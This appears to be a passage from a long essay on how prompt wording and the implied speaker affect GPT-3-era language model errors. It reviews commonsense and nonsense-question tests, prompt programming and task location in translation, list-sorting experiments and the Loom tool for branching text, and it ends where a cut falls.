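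Later researchers could look inside the network. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave base models few-shot prompts in which every example had the wrong label, and read off the models' predictions partway through their stack of layers. The six-billion-parameter model GPT-J averaged 65.5% across 14 classification tasks with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. When the researchers disabled the layers after the sixteenth, the average with wrong examples rose to 47.7%. The late layers were evidently overriding some correct answers, in part through components that copy the wrong labels from earlier in the prompt.

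This partly supports the idea that a model can have the right answer and then alter it. Disabling the late layers recovered only about 37% of the accuracy GPT-J had lost, and the larger GPT-NeoX barely improved, from 45.2% to 46.1%. Copying a wrong label is also a cruder process than working out what an ignorant person would say.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied characters more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had instruction-trained models play historical figures such as Darwin. To estimate whether a model represented a statement as true or false, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Prompting a model to play a figure changed what it said but had little effect on the probe readings. Fine-tuning the larger model on 300 in-character answers moved the readings for the era's false beliefs only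 0.05 of the way from "false" to "true", and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. A more intensive kind of character training moved the readings 0.12 of the way, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

So a model can assert a falsehood in character while its internal representation of the facts stays much the same. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether it is true. They also took their readings from statements they showed the model, not from answers it was producing. The finding makes it more credible that the correct answer remains available during role-play, but it doesn't show that a model computes that answer and then changes it.

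### Newer models told to know less

If errors belong to the character, a weaker character should make more of them. This effect is hard to find in present-day assistants. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six instruction-trained models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, adding that the student might not always answer correctly. Real pupils averaged 68.7%, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. In the earlier calculation's terms, the "novice" was right about 97% of the time, so the choice of character made little difference.

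Luz de Araujo and colleagues also varied the character's education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, and found the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. Expert characters are no more dependable. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that an expert description lowered the score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%.

The 2020 argument was about models trained only to predict text, so these results don't refute it. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction training gives a model one consistent voice and leaves it less able to take on a personality from the context. But the results do mean that most of an assistant's mistakes need another explanation, since assistants tend not to make a character's mistakes even when asked to.

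The simpler explanation, that the prompt fails to call up the ability, still applies to them. *Who's Asking?* (2025) examined 2,000 cases in which a description of the person asking changed whether a model answered a factual question correctly. In 868 of those cases, the model replied that it didn't know the answer, although it had given one when the prompt described nobody.

### Can the argument excuse any failure?

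The player who had tested the calculator and the console thought Yudkowsky was making an "outrageously one-sided demand for rigor". The player wrote that if someone demanded definitive proof that God had not burned an image of the Virgin Mary into a piece of toast, Yudkowsky would tear the demand to shreds. The complaint is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who had said only that GPT-3 might have hidden an ability. But it is a serious objection to anyone who explains away each failure after the fact, because a defender can always suggest that the mathematician was a bad one, that the calculator was broken, or that another prompt might have worked.

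In any particular case, though, testers can check the argument, because it implies that the right answer is the likely continuation for some speaker. Anyone who offers the excuse should be able to describe that speaker in advance, and the model should then do well. Suppose a tester tries experts, textbooks and computer programs, words each prompt in several ways, puts correct worked examples before the question, and reads the probabilities directly. If accuracy stays at the novice's level throughout, the reasonable conclusion is that the model lacks the ability. Some untried prompt might still work, but that possibility alone is no reason to think one does.

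A fairly small test can be enough to reject a specific excuse for a model's errors. An expert who is right 95% of the time would score 10 or less on 20 independent questions about once in 90 million attempts. After such a score, either the prompt did not establish an expert or the model can't answer like one. The tester can look into the first possibility by asking the same character a few questions from another field the model is known to handle.

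The kind of mistake is also evidence of where it came from. A novice's errors should be ones that novices make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If the "novice" and the "expert" make the same strange error, it more likely comes from the network than from the character.

One explanation of this sort got a rough check in 2020. In the discussion of Demski's question, Donald Hobson suggested that GPT-3 might talk nonsense in dialogues between a human and an AI because most such dialogues on the internet came from older, worse programs. If so, prompts that mention an AI should get worse answers than prompts that don't. Branwen had wondered about this too, but had noticed no difference in quality. He suspected that there was very little real dialogue with AI online, and that fiction, in which the AI talks just as well as the human, might outweigh it.

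## Commonsense and nonsense questions as tests of the argument

If GPT-3's mistakes depend partly on who seems to be speaking, or on what kind of text the prompt resembles, some of them should disappear when a tester rewrites the prompt without changing the question. In the summer of 2020, critics published long lists of GPT-3's mistakes, and other people tried rewriting the prompts. Some failures went away at once, others lasted until OpenAI released newer models, and a few had causes unrelated to the speaker.

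### Cranberry juice and the 157 tests

The best-known list came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) describes about 80 short passages that GPT-3 had to continue. Summers-Stay ran nearly every passage twice, at temperatures 0 and 0.7, for a total of 157 tests. Marcus and Davis scored 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

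Marcus and Davis rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon first, and discarded those the game continued sensibly, without recording how many. Branwen pointed out that GPT-3 then solved about half of the prompts the game had failed on, and he took this as a warning against using the game to test the model. But luck could produce much the same pattern, since a model that continues a passage sensibly half the time can easily fail in the game and succeed on the next attempt.

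In one test passage, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, you are very thirsty, and you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In their magazine article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) attributed this to word association, because phrases like that often follow phrases like "so you drink it". A defender of GPT-3 could give a similar but more favorable explanation, that when a story mentions you can't smell your drink, it is usually about poison.

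The full list includes versions of the passage with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital in all three, and Marcus and Davis scored these as successes. But if GPT-3 predicts harm whatever the drink is, neither these successes nor the grape juice failure is good evidence of whether it can distinguish poisonous drinks from safe ones.

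Marcus and Davis also found a prompt that worked. In it, they wrote that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, repeated the same story, and offered two answers. GPT-3 chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will get the right answer. That is a good reason not to take GPT-3's advice about drinks, but a weaker reason to conclude, as they do, that it has "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean. The success is also weak evidence for the defender, since random guessing would be right half the time. The obvious control is to put bleach into the longer prompt and see whether GPT-3 switches to "dangerous", but the article doesn't include this test.

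### Surreal stories and unlucky samples

One blogger complained that Marcus and Davis had written surreal situations and marked GPT-3 down for continuing them in the same spirit. In one situation, you have no spoon for your cold tomato soup, so you try to drink it with your eyeglasses. GPT-3 had you ask your neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis scored this as a failure because "No one in a restaurant asks their neighbor to share a spoon." The blogger replied that nobody tries to drink soup with their eyeglasses, either. In another version of the juice story, your brother catches you drinking, and the look on his face makes you stop. Marcus and Davis objected that he had no reason to look concerned, but a longer story could easily include one.

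The complaint is fair, so the list overstates the number of errors. But the complaint doesn't excuse all of them, because at least two of the passages don't obviously invite an absurd continuation. In one, the dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3's continuation has you cut the door in half with a table saw, which doesn't widen the doorway. In the other, somebody has emptied two boxes of dishwashing detergent over the flour you need for bread, and at both settings GPT-3's continuation has you dig through the detergent to get to the flour.

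GPT-3's answer to the door passage also changed with the temperature setting. At 0.7, it continued the passage by taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis scored as a success. In another passage, you stir lemonade with a cigarette. At 0.7, the continuation moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which counted as a success. The magazine article prints six failures, including the saw and the cremation association, and links to the full list. On at least those two passages, GPT-3 succeeded with the same prompt at a different temperature. These two failures are good evidence that it was unreliable, which was part of Marcus and Davis's case, but they don't show that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

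### The same passages two years later

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried the six published failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6 in *My Bet* (2022). The new model suggested taking the legs off the table, for example, but it still failed to follow a conversation about whether to buy a boy called Jack a top.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had tested only old failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. They ran 80 passages from the original set on text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

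| Score | Share of the 157 tests in 2020 | Share of the 80 tests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 45% | 50% |
| Failure | 45% | 40% |
| Flawed | 10% | 10% |

With so few passages, a rise of five percentage points could easily be chance. Some answers got worse. When six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, the 2020 model gave the correct total of seven, but the 2022 model gave five. However, Davis and Marcus graded strictly. One continuation sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but they failed it for adding that you could ask for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. They agreed that the newer model was much less prone to bizarre answers and strange tangents, an improvement that their three categories mostly don't show.

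Some failures went away with the newer model on an unchanged prompt. When heavy rain had soaked the flour, the 2020 model dried it out at both settings, while the 2022 model went to the store for more. The 2022 model still failed on the flour under the detergent. It dug through the detergent and suggested sifting or washing it out, though it added that a new sack would be easier.

Alexander's article has a much clearer example of a failure that depended on wording. Marcus had given GPT-2 the opening "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", expecting "English", and got "Spanish". GPT-3 also wrote "Spanish", and went on to make the speaker a proud Latina. Alexander argued that Americans don't tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so somebody who mentions a language probably means another one. "Spanish" was therefore arguably the better prediction of what such a speaker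 would say. When Alexander changed the opening to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", GPT-3 wrote "English".

### How many eyes does the sun have?

Kevin Lacker, a programmer with early access to GPT-3, had published a different sort of test, *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in July 2020. He used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which listed five factual questions with correct answers. Lacker (2020) reported that GPT-3 did well on trivia but also answered questions that had no answer. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense. He also warned that his prompt included no nonsense questions and that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

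After five questions with straight answers, the most likely next line is another straight answer. Suppose GPT-3 assigned a 95% probability to a question being nonsense, but only 5% of the people answering such a quiz would object. A good predictor would give an objection a probability of just under 5%. Lacker's prompt can't distinguish a model that fails to detect nonsense from one that detects it and predicts that the speaker will answer as if the question made sense.

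Nick Cammarata of OpenAI changed the speaker by writing a prompt that introduced a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. The prompt included two examples. With it, GPT-3 rejected the question about bonks. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tested this approach on more questions, using a longer list of examples and temperature 0.

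| Type of question | Questions | Correctly treated as sensible or as nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 10 | 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | 10 | 8 |
| Physical feats, mostly impossible | 6 | 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | 10 | 5 |
| Nonsense | 15 | 14 |

GPT-3 missed only one nonsense question, which asked for the volume of a square. Most of its other mistakes were on questions it could not have answered, such as what Sabeti had in his pocket. So a new prompt fixed Lacker's most striking failure with the 2020 model, and the result held across far more questions than the single success with grape juice.

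But GPT-3 was partly copying the examples. When asked how a hard drive works, it first answered "yo be real", apparently because both "How" questions in the prompt were nonsense. It answered correctly after Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions, and the table counts the corrected answer. GPT-3 also rejected six of the eight sensible questions he adapted from the nonsense examples, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which was based on an example about rainbows and Hawaii.

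The "brilliant AI" treated all six questions about physical feats as sensible and got four wrong, answering, for instance, that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. An expert speaker would know better, so it is hard to attribute this mistake to the character.

### Nonsense, or only unusual?

The dispute resumed in June 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender used similar questions in *The Economist* to argue that GPT-3 had a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath its surface. One question was when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. Rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) with a version of the "yo be real" prompt. Rictic flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, used text-davinci-002 at its default settings, and published the only attempt. The model reliably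 separated Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions from real ones.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He noted that "yo be real" is also a natural reply to a question that nobody could be expected to answer. He therefore allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He gave one example of each, asked about 25 questions, and published all of them.

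The model labeled three meaningful questions nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It responded "I don't know" to some easy ones, such as whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. But it treated the name of the prophet Amos's mother as unknown and the name of his pet lobster as nonsense, which is the distinction Davis wanted. He judged it better than chance but "certainly not reliable".

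Davis also tried some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, which had no "I don't know" option. The questions that had produced "I don't know" now produced wrong answers. So "I don't know" was a reasonable answer to at least those questions, even the ones a person would have found easy.

Other people got mixed results. One commenter on rictic's post got "yo be real" for a question about President Harding's great-grandparents, while another used the same prompt and got names, though apparently wrong ones. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, asked GPT-3 about the Golden Gate Bridge and got the date 1978. After he told it to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions, it did. But when he also asked for explanations, it called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants come in different sizes. That looks much like the mistake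 Davis had predicted.

Another commenter objected that telling a model in the prompt to expect nonsense questions makes them far easier to spot. Suppose a model flags a question as nonsense only when it gives that a probability of at least 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the starting probability is 1 in 10,000, the question's wording must raise the odds about 40,000-fold. If the prompt makes the starting probability one in three, the odds start at 1 to 2 and need to rise only eightfold. A crude clue might be enough for that, such as the words "transported" and "Egypt" in a question about a bridge in California.

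This is a strong argument against treating "yo be real" as proof of understanding. But it doesn't make Lacker's test fair, because his prompt also made the speaker unlikely to object. A fairer test would show the speaker objecting once, then ask hundreds of sensible questions with an occasional absurd one.

### Numbers, letters and a frog in a box

Lacker found several failures that have little to do with who is speaking. When asked what comes before 10,000, GPT-3 replied "Nine thousand and ninety-nine". It also had trouble keeping track of objects. When one of two pencils was taken out of a box and a frog was put in, GPT-3 answered that the box contained only the frog.

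GPT-3 is worse at arithmetic because it receives text as tokens rather than individual digits, and the same long number may be one token or several. Branwen reports that Matt Brockman tested thousands of sums and found that accuracy rose several-fold when the numbers had commas. Commas split a number into groups of at most three digits, which the network encodes more consistently. Numbers with commas may also be more common in real written arithmetic, so tokens may not be the whole explanation. But Lacker's 10,000 already had a comma, so a missing comma can't explain his result.

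Words have the same problem. GPT-3 got better at anagrams when people put spaces between the letters. Rhyme was harder to improve, and Branwen tried several formats, including phonetic spelling, without a major improvement. If the tokens leave out how words sound, a prompt that describes a great poet won't supply that information.

The failure on the frog question probably has another cause. The network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with several steps may not fit into one short answer. People found that GPT-3 could solve some maths problems it otherwise failed if the prompt had it work through the steps in a dialogue. The new prompt fixes these failures, but much of the improvement comes from the written steps, and a cleverer character who answered immediately might do no better.

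GPT-3 kept failing at some tasks despite every attempt. Branwen gave it examples of parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities of its answers. They stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. This suggests that GPT-3 could not learn the task from a prompt, at least in that format.

### Why later success doesn't settle it

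By the end of 2022, commenters on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's new assistant, got Hofstadter and Bender's examples right without any warning about nonsense. Alexander had already argued that Marcus's examples did not show a lasting limit, because the next model usually got them right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted this as true but incomplete.

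A newer model's answers are evidence about where language models were heading, but much weaker evidence about the GPT-3 of 2020, because the newer model has different weights. It may know more, or it may have had similar knowledge already and become more likely to use it after OpenAI trained it to behave as an assistant. OpenAI could also have corrected well-known failures one by one. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) discusses this suspicion in relation to questions from the economist Gary Smith, such as whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. When Alexander retried Marcus's old GPT-2 prompts, he checked for such corrections by adding a similar question to each, and found no sign of them.

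With Sabeti's prompt, the GPT-3 of 2020 already rejected the nonsense question "How many eyes does a foot have?", so some of ChatGPT's improvement on such questions may be a greater tendency to object. There is no comparable result for the question about the flour under the detergent. If a newer model answers that the flour should be thrown away, that may simply be because it has learned more about detergent.

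## The prompt as a description of a document

The prompt that got GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" was the start of a conversation in which somebody objects to nonsense. GPT-3 continued the conversation without being given a definition of nonsense. In 2020 Gwern Branwen turned this approach into general advice. He told users to imagine that a person had already written the text they wanted, consider how its first few sentences would sound, and type those. He called this "prompt programming" because the prompt did the job of a program.

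To get a simple summary, for example, a user could write "My second grader asked me what this passage means:" and paste in the passage. Direct requests were more likely to go wrong. Branwen warned that asking for the plot of Harry Potter in the style of Hemingway might produce a dozen foul-mouthed reviews of twentieth-century novels. When GPT-3 kept drifting from literary parody into reviews, he wrote the first two or three sentences of the parody himself. He also told users to avoid typos, because careless writing is usually followed by more careless writing.

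### Four openings for one story

A small experiment from July 2020 shows that changing one line of a prompt can change the quality of GPT-3's output. In *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti gave GPT-3 the title "They Come From The Earth" and an invented author, and varied only the line above them. The four versions introduced the text as an award-winning short story, as a short story, with the words "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and as a short story from fanfiction.net. He expected the quality to fall in that order.

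Sabeti printed the first five stories from each prompt and reported that the results matched his expectation. In one "award winning" story, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one of the fanfiction.net stories, children find black things moving in the dirt, and scientists explain that these are cockroaches. Sabeti also found more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fanfiction.net set.

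He judged the stories himself, knowing which prompt had produced each, and a blind reader would have been a better judge. Five stories per prompt is also very few. The sets overlap in quality, since a fanfiction.net story about a hungry hunter who hears something squishing toward him is at least as competent as several of the others. Still, the cockroach story is hard to imagine under the first heading.

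Sabeti left out four of his 24 outputs because they weren't stories. The four included a summary and a copyright notice, both of which could plausibly appear below a title and an author's name.

### Translating with ten examples or none

Most such advice circulated on blogs and social media until February 2021, when Reynolds and McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. Brown and colleagues had called GPT-3 a few-shot learner, but Reynolds and McDonell's main claim was that it often learns nothing from the examples in a few-shot prompt. They argued that it instead uses the examples to identify which of the tasks it can already do it should perform. They called this "task location".

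Translation supports the argument because nobody could learn French from ten sentences. The vocabulary and grammar must already be in the model's weights. If the examples only identify the task, a clear enough prompt with no examples should work about as well.

Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two smaller GPT-3 models. They first reproduced the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, then tried two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt puts the label "French:" before the source sentence and ends with "English:" on the next line. The "master translator" prompt has a French phrase followed by the statement that the masterful French translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

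| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon format, with two labels and no examples, scored 5.4 points higher than the original format with ten examples. On Babbage it scored 1.6 points lower, although the master translator prompt scored higher than the original. Comparing prompts within the colon format is more informative because only the number of examples changes. Adding ten examples raised the score by 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage.

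Adding a single example to the colon prompt lowered its score by more than five points on both models. When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs, they found that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of a continuing narrative, so content from the example appeared in the translation. Ten unrelated sentences are much less plausible as parts of one narrative.

They also noticed that the original zero-shot prompt often produced no translation. Instead, the model wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. If those outputs scored roughly zero and real attempts scored about 33, Curie's 18.7 would mean that it attempted a translation only about 56% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because BLEU is not a simple average over sentences. They predicted that excluding the outputs with no attempted translation would bring the zero-shot and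 many-shot scores close together, but did not test this.

The results support task location for translation, with some reservations. The GPT-3 paper had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for the model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie, higher than any of their own scores. They could not fit 64 examples in a prompt through the API, and when they tried to reproduce the paper's other scores, they mostly got lower ones. They also wrote that simple reformatting improved most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, but they gave figures only for translation.

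One of the two later denied thinking that zero-shot prompts are always better, and gave the counterexample of "Roish", a made-up language that adds "ro" to the words of an English sentence. Roish can't have been in GPT-3's training data, so the prompt needs a demonstration of the rule.

### Ruling out the wrong documents

The colon prompt, which ends with the label "English:", works well partly because hardly anything except English makes sense after it. If the prompt is instead "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, a second French sentence is a reasonable continuation, because the passage to be translated may be longer than one sentence. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence" or putting the sentence in quotation marks makes that continuation less likely.

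Reynolds and McDonell concluded that a good prompt must be consistent with the output the user wants and inconsistent with the outputs they don't want. They warned against picturing a single person writing the output, because the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue the text. An ambiguous prompt therefore gets continuations that seem to come from different people.

A well-known character or situation in a prompt can quickly narrow the possible continuations. A user can put a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand, whose names bring in assumptions that would take paragraphs to spell out. For thorough, simple explanations and frank corrections, Reynolds and McDonell recommended a dialogue between a teacher and a student, where readers already expect those qualities. A prompt that lists them as requirements might read like the set-up for a comedy in which the other speaker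 grows more and more exasperated.

Their most elaborate prompt describes an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question and creates a simulation of them. GPT-3 fills in the qualifications, the name and the answer. For the question of how to ensure that advanced AI is aligned, GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk, and the narrator, also written by GPT-3, was surprised that the expert wasn't a philosopher or a computer scientist.

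Further trials of this prompt had mixed results. Asked why the sky is blue, GPT-3 chose Carl Sagan, who correctly explained the scattering of light. Given a short algebra problem, it chose John von Neumann, who "stared at me silently" each time the narrator repeated the question. Von Neumann could have solved the problem instantly, but the story had reached a point where silence was a likely next line, and the first silence made another even more likely.

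### Making the model show its working

Reynolds and McDonell asked GPT-3 to find f(f(3)) when f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 often fails at such problems when it has to answer at once, so they used openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". They built on Zachary Robertson's *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), in which a person guided GPT-3 through the steps. To add up a list, Robertson used one copy of the model to read off the first number and another to keep a running total.

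If the model gives a verdict before its reasoning, the reasoning can only justify that verdict. But if the verdict comes last, a program must detect when the reasoning is over. Reynolds and McDonell had the program check, after each token, how probable the words "Thus, the correct answer is" had become, and insert them when that probability peaked.

In the paper's printed example, GPT-3 made a mistake. It wrote that f(f(3)) = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, when the answer is f(9) = 81. One author later admitted to having thought the reasoning was correct, and said that nobody pointed out the mistake for months. In one set of five published trials of such openings, on this problem and a multiple-choice analogy, GPT-3 got one right. So the paper had a good argument for written steps but little evidence that they worked. Better evidence came from later experiments, which found that including worked steps in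 a few examples raises accuracy on problems that need several steps.

### Sorting a list as Python documentation

Sorting numbers is a cleaner test than telling stories because every list has one right answer. A user can ask for the sorted list directly, or write a page of programming documentation in which the sorted list comes next. Aivean's script *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task* (2021) uses a documentation prompt. The prompt explains that Python's sort function puts a list in ascending order if you "simply call list.sort()", gives an example list of 20 random numbers, and ends with "list.sort() =>". Aivean wrote the script for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and published no scores.

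The argument for such a prompt is that documentation usually shows correct output, whereas a person sorting numbers by hand may make mistakes. A co-author of the prompt-programming paper also reported that list-sorting accuracy fell steadily as examples were added after a description of the task.

A later test compared these prompts on davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI released after GPT-3. This model is different from the text-davinci-002 used in the nonsense tests. The test used lists of ten numbers because the model easily sorted lists of five with any of the prompts.

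| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | about 60% |
| Python documentation, no examples | about 60% |
| Plain, 32 examples | about 25% |

The documentation prompt had no visible advantage over the plain one. A fuller run of the same test, with 200 lists per prompt, could miss a real advantage of up to about ten points, but not a large one. Including examples hurt performance again. On Mixtral 8x7B, another base model, results did not differ meaningfully between the prompts at any list length. The Python prompt is therefore poor evidence that imitating an expert document improves a model's performance, at least on these later models.

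The harm from examples is hard to explain if the model estimates how competent the writer is. After 32 correctly sorted lists, a good predictor should be nearly certain that the writer sorts reliably, by the same reasoning that made John's first wrong answer so damaging. Accuracy should have risen, but it fell by more than half. Perhaps the numbers in the earlier lists interfere with sorting the new one, or the model falls back on a cruder way of copying the pattern.

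### What examples do

Later work confirms part of the task-location claim. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that few-shot examples can help with classification even when their labels are random, as long as the examples show the right kind of input and the possible labels. Such examples identify the task without teaching the correct answers.

But the content of examples can matter a lot. GPT-J became much less accurate when Halawi and colleagues gave it examples with consistently wrong labels, so it must have used the way the examples paired inputs with labels. *Who models the models that model models* reports experiments in which GPT-3 predicted outputs from lists of numerical inputs and outputs, including some from problems made up for the experiments. Adding an opening line to tell GPT-3 that these were the inputs and outputs of a function made no difference to its accuracy. GPT-3 could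 not have stored the answers to made-up problems, so it had to get the rule from the examples.

A defender of task location could reply that "find the rule in these numbers" is a task GPT-3 already knew. That may be true, but almost any learning from examples could be described this way, which makes the claim much weaker. Reynolds and McDonell's original version, limited to cases like translation, is easier to test and has held up better.

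Examples can still make current models perform worse. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) tested code-writing prompts on GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. A prompt with no examples gave the best Java result, with 42.17% of solutions correct. Giving the model the same three examples for every problem made its results less stable and often worse. Choosing three examples similar to each problem recovered most of the loss, bringing the score within 1.3 percentage points of the best.

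### From the document to its author

Reynolds and McDonell come close to concluding from these results that the model simulates a text's writer. They write that predicting GPT-3's reaction to a prompt "involves modelling virtual human writer(s)", because text depends on what its writer knows and wants, and predicting it well requires some model of both. They add that this is different from treating GPT-3 as a person.

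One of them later objected, reasonably, that a network that learns noughts and crosses from human games doesn't need a theory of the players' minds, because a much simpler rule predicts their moves. The reply was that language refers to everything people think about, so no such simple rule will work in general. This is convincing for a novel or an argument between physicists, but much less so for a sorted list, which anyone can predict from the numbers alone.

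Sabeti's stories are the best evidence here that GPT-3's output depends on the source a prompt implies, because a claim about where the story came from changed how GPT-3 wrote it. The translation scores are weaker evidence. On Curie, the prompt describing a flawless translator scored 32.9, and the one with only two labels scored 33.3. The translator prompt scored three points higher on Babbage, but the prompts also differ in length and layout. Most of the improvement over the original prompt could have come from making it obvious that English should follow.

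Some effects of wording have no obvious connection to an author. Reordering the same few-shot examples can change a model's accuracy considerably, even though the implied writer is the same, and an order that suits one model may not suit another. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested various few-shot prompts on a sentiment task. Babbage averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points between prompts, and the larger Curie did no better. *Ask Me in a Different Way* describes work by Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho in which GPT-3's best prompt format scored about 60% and the average format about 54%. When someone tries several prompts and then explains why the best one worked, it may have done best only by chance.

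One can also explain almost any output by choosing a suitable "author" for it. In September 2022 Riley Goodside had text-davinci-002 explain sorting algorithms as Geoffrey Chaucer, and noted that the explanations became less correct in that style. The real Chaucer knew nothing about algorithms, so the model was presumably imitating a modern writer doing an impression of him. If the model had replied in character that it had never heard of an array, that reply would also have counted as simulating the author.

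A better test would change the implied translator and the format separately. The tester could keep the labels "French:" and "English:" and put them under a heading that describes either a professional's translations or a beginner's homework. If the translations under the homework heading are worse, and contain the mistakes that beginners make, the implied translator matters. The tester could then keep the professional heading and change only the labels and line breaks. A large effect would have to come from the format, since the implied translator would be the same.

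## Branching text and the Loom interface

Tests like these need many continuations of each prompt, because a single continuation is one random draw from everything the prompt allows. AI Dungeon showed players one continuation at a time, and a retry replaced it with another. Gwern Branwen described text generation as a wide tree, with such a player seeing only one branch, "blind to all the options". Loom, a program for writing with GPT-3, keeps and displays the other branches.

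Astral Codex Ten credits Loom to Janus. According to a blog post quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, Loom was built because AI Dungeon could save only one version of each adventure. Players could copy an adventure and continue the copy differently, but the game didn't record where the copies diverged, which became confusing after a few copies. Reynolds and McDonell's *Multiversal views on language models*, from February 2021, reports several months of building and testing such tools, so the first versions of Loom probably date from late 2020.

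### From a prompt to a tree

The user types a prompt, which becomes the root of a tree, and chooses how many continuations to generate and how long they should be. If the user asks for five of about 50 words each, Loom requests them from GPT-3 and attaches each to the root as a separate node. The user then picks one and generates five more from there.

The program's code page, socketteer's *loom*, lists two main views. The tree view shows the nodes and the connections between them. The reading view shows one node with all its ancestors above it, so it looks like an ordinary linear story. GPT-3 writes each continuation using only the text on that path and any background notes the user has added, so events in one branch don't affect the branches beside it.

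The user can go back to an earlier node and read another of its continuations or generate new ones. The old branches stay in the tree, which Loom can save as a file. The user can also edit a node, or give it two parents so that separate plots lead to the same ending.

Loom also lets the user click on a single token in the story, step through the alternatives, and swap one in. Another panel plots the likely next tokens as blocks, followed by the tokens that might come after each. If "left" has a probability of 40%, and "the" has a 50% chance of following it, "left the" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. When the user clicks on "left", Loom rescales the plot to start from there, and "the" now counts for half. The user can also enter the real continuation of a text, and Loom colours its blocks black to show how well the model predicted it.

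Reynolds and McDonell found that branching after a fixed number of tokens worked poorly. At some points in a story, the model gives one token a probability of more than 99%, and forcing a second branch there produces nonsense. Their alternative was to draw different tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a token with a probability of 99% will nearly always be the only branch. If the probabilities are 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%, the program needs at least four branches. A tree grown this way has long stretches with no branches, then places where the story could go several ways.

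### Facts the text has not settled

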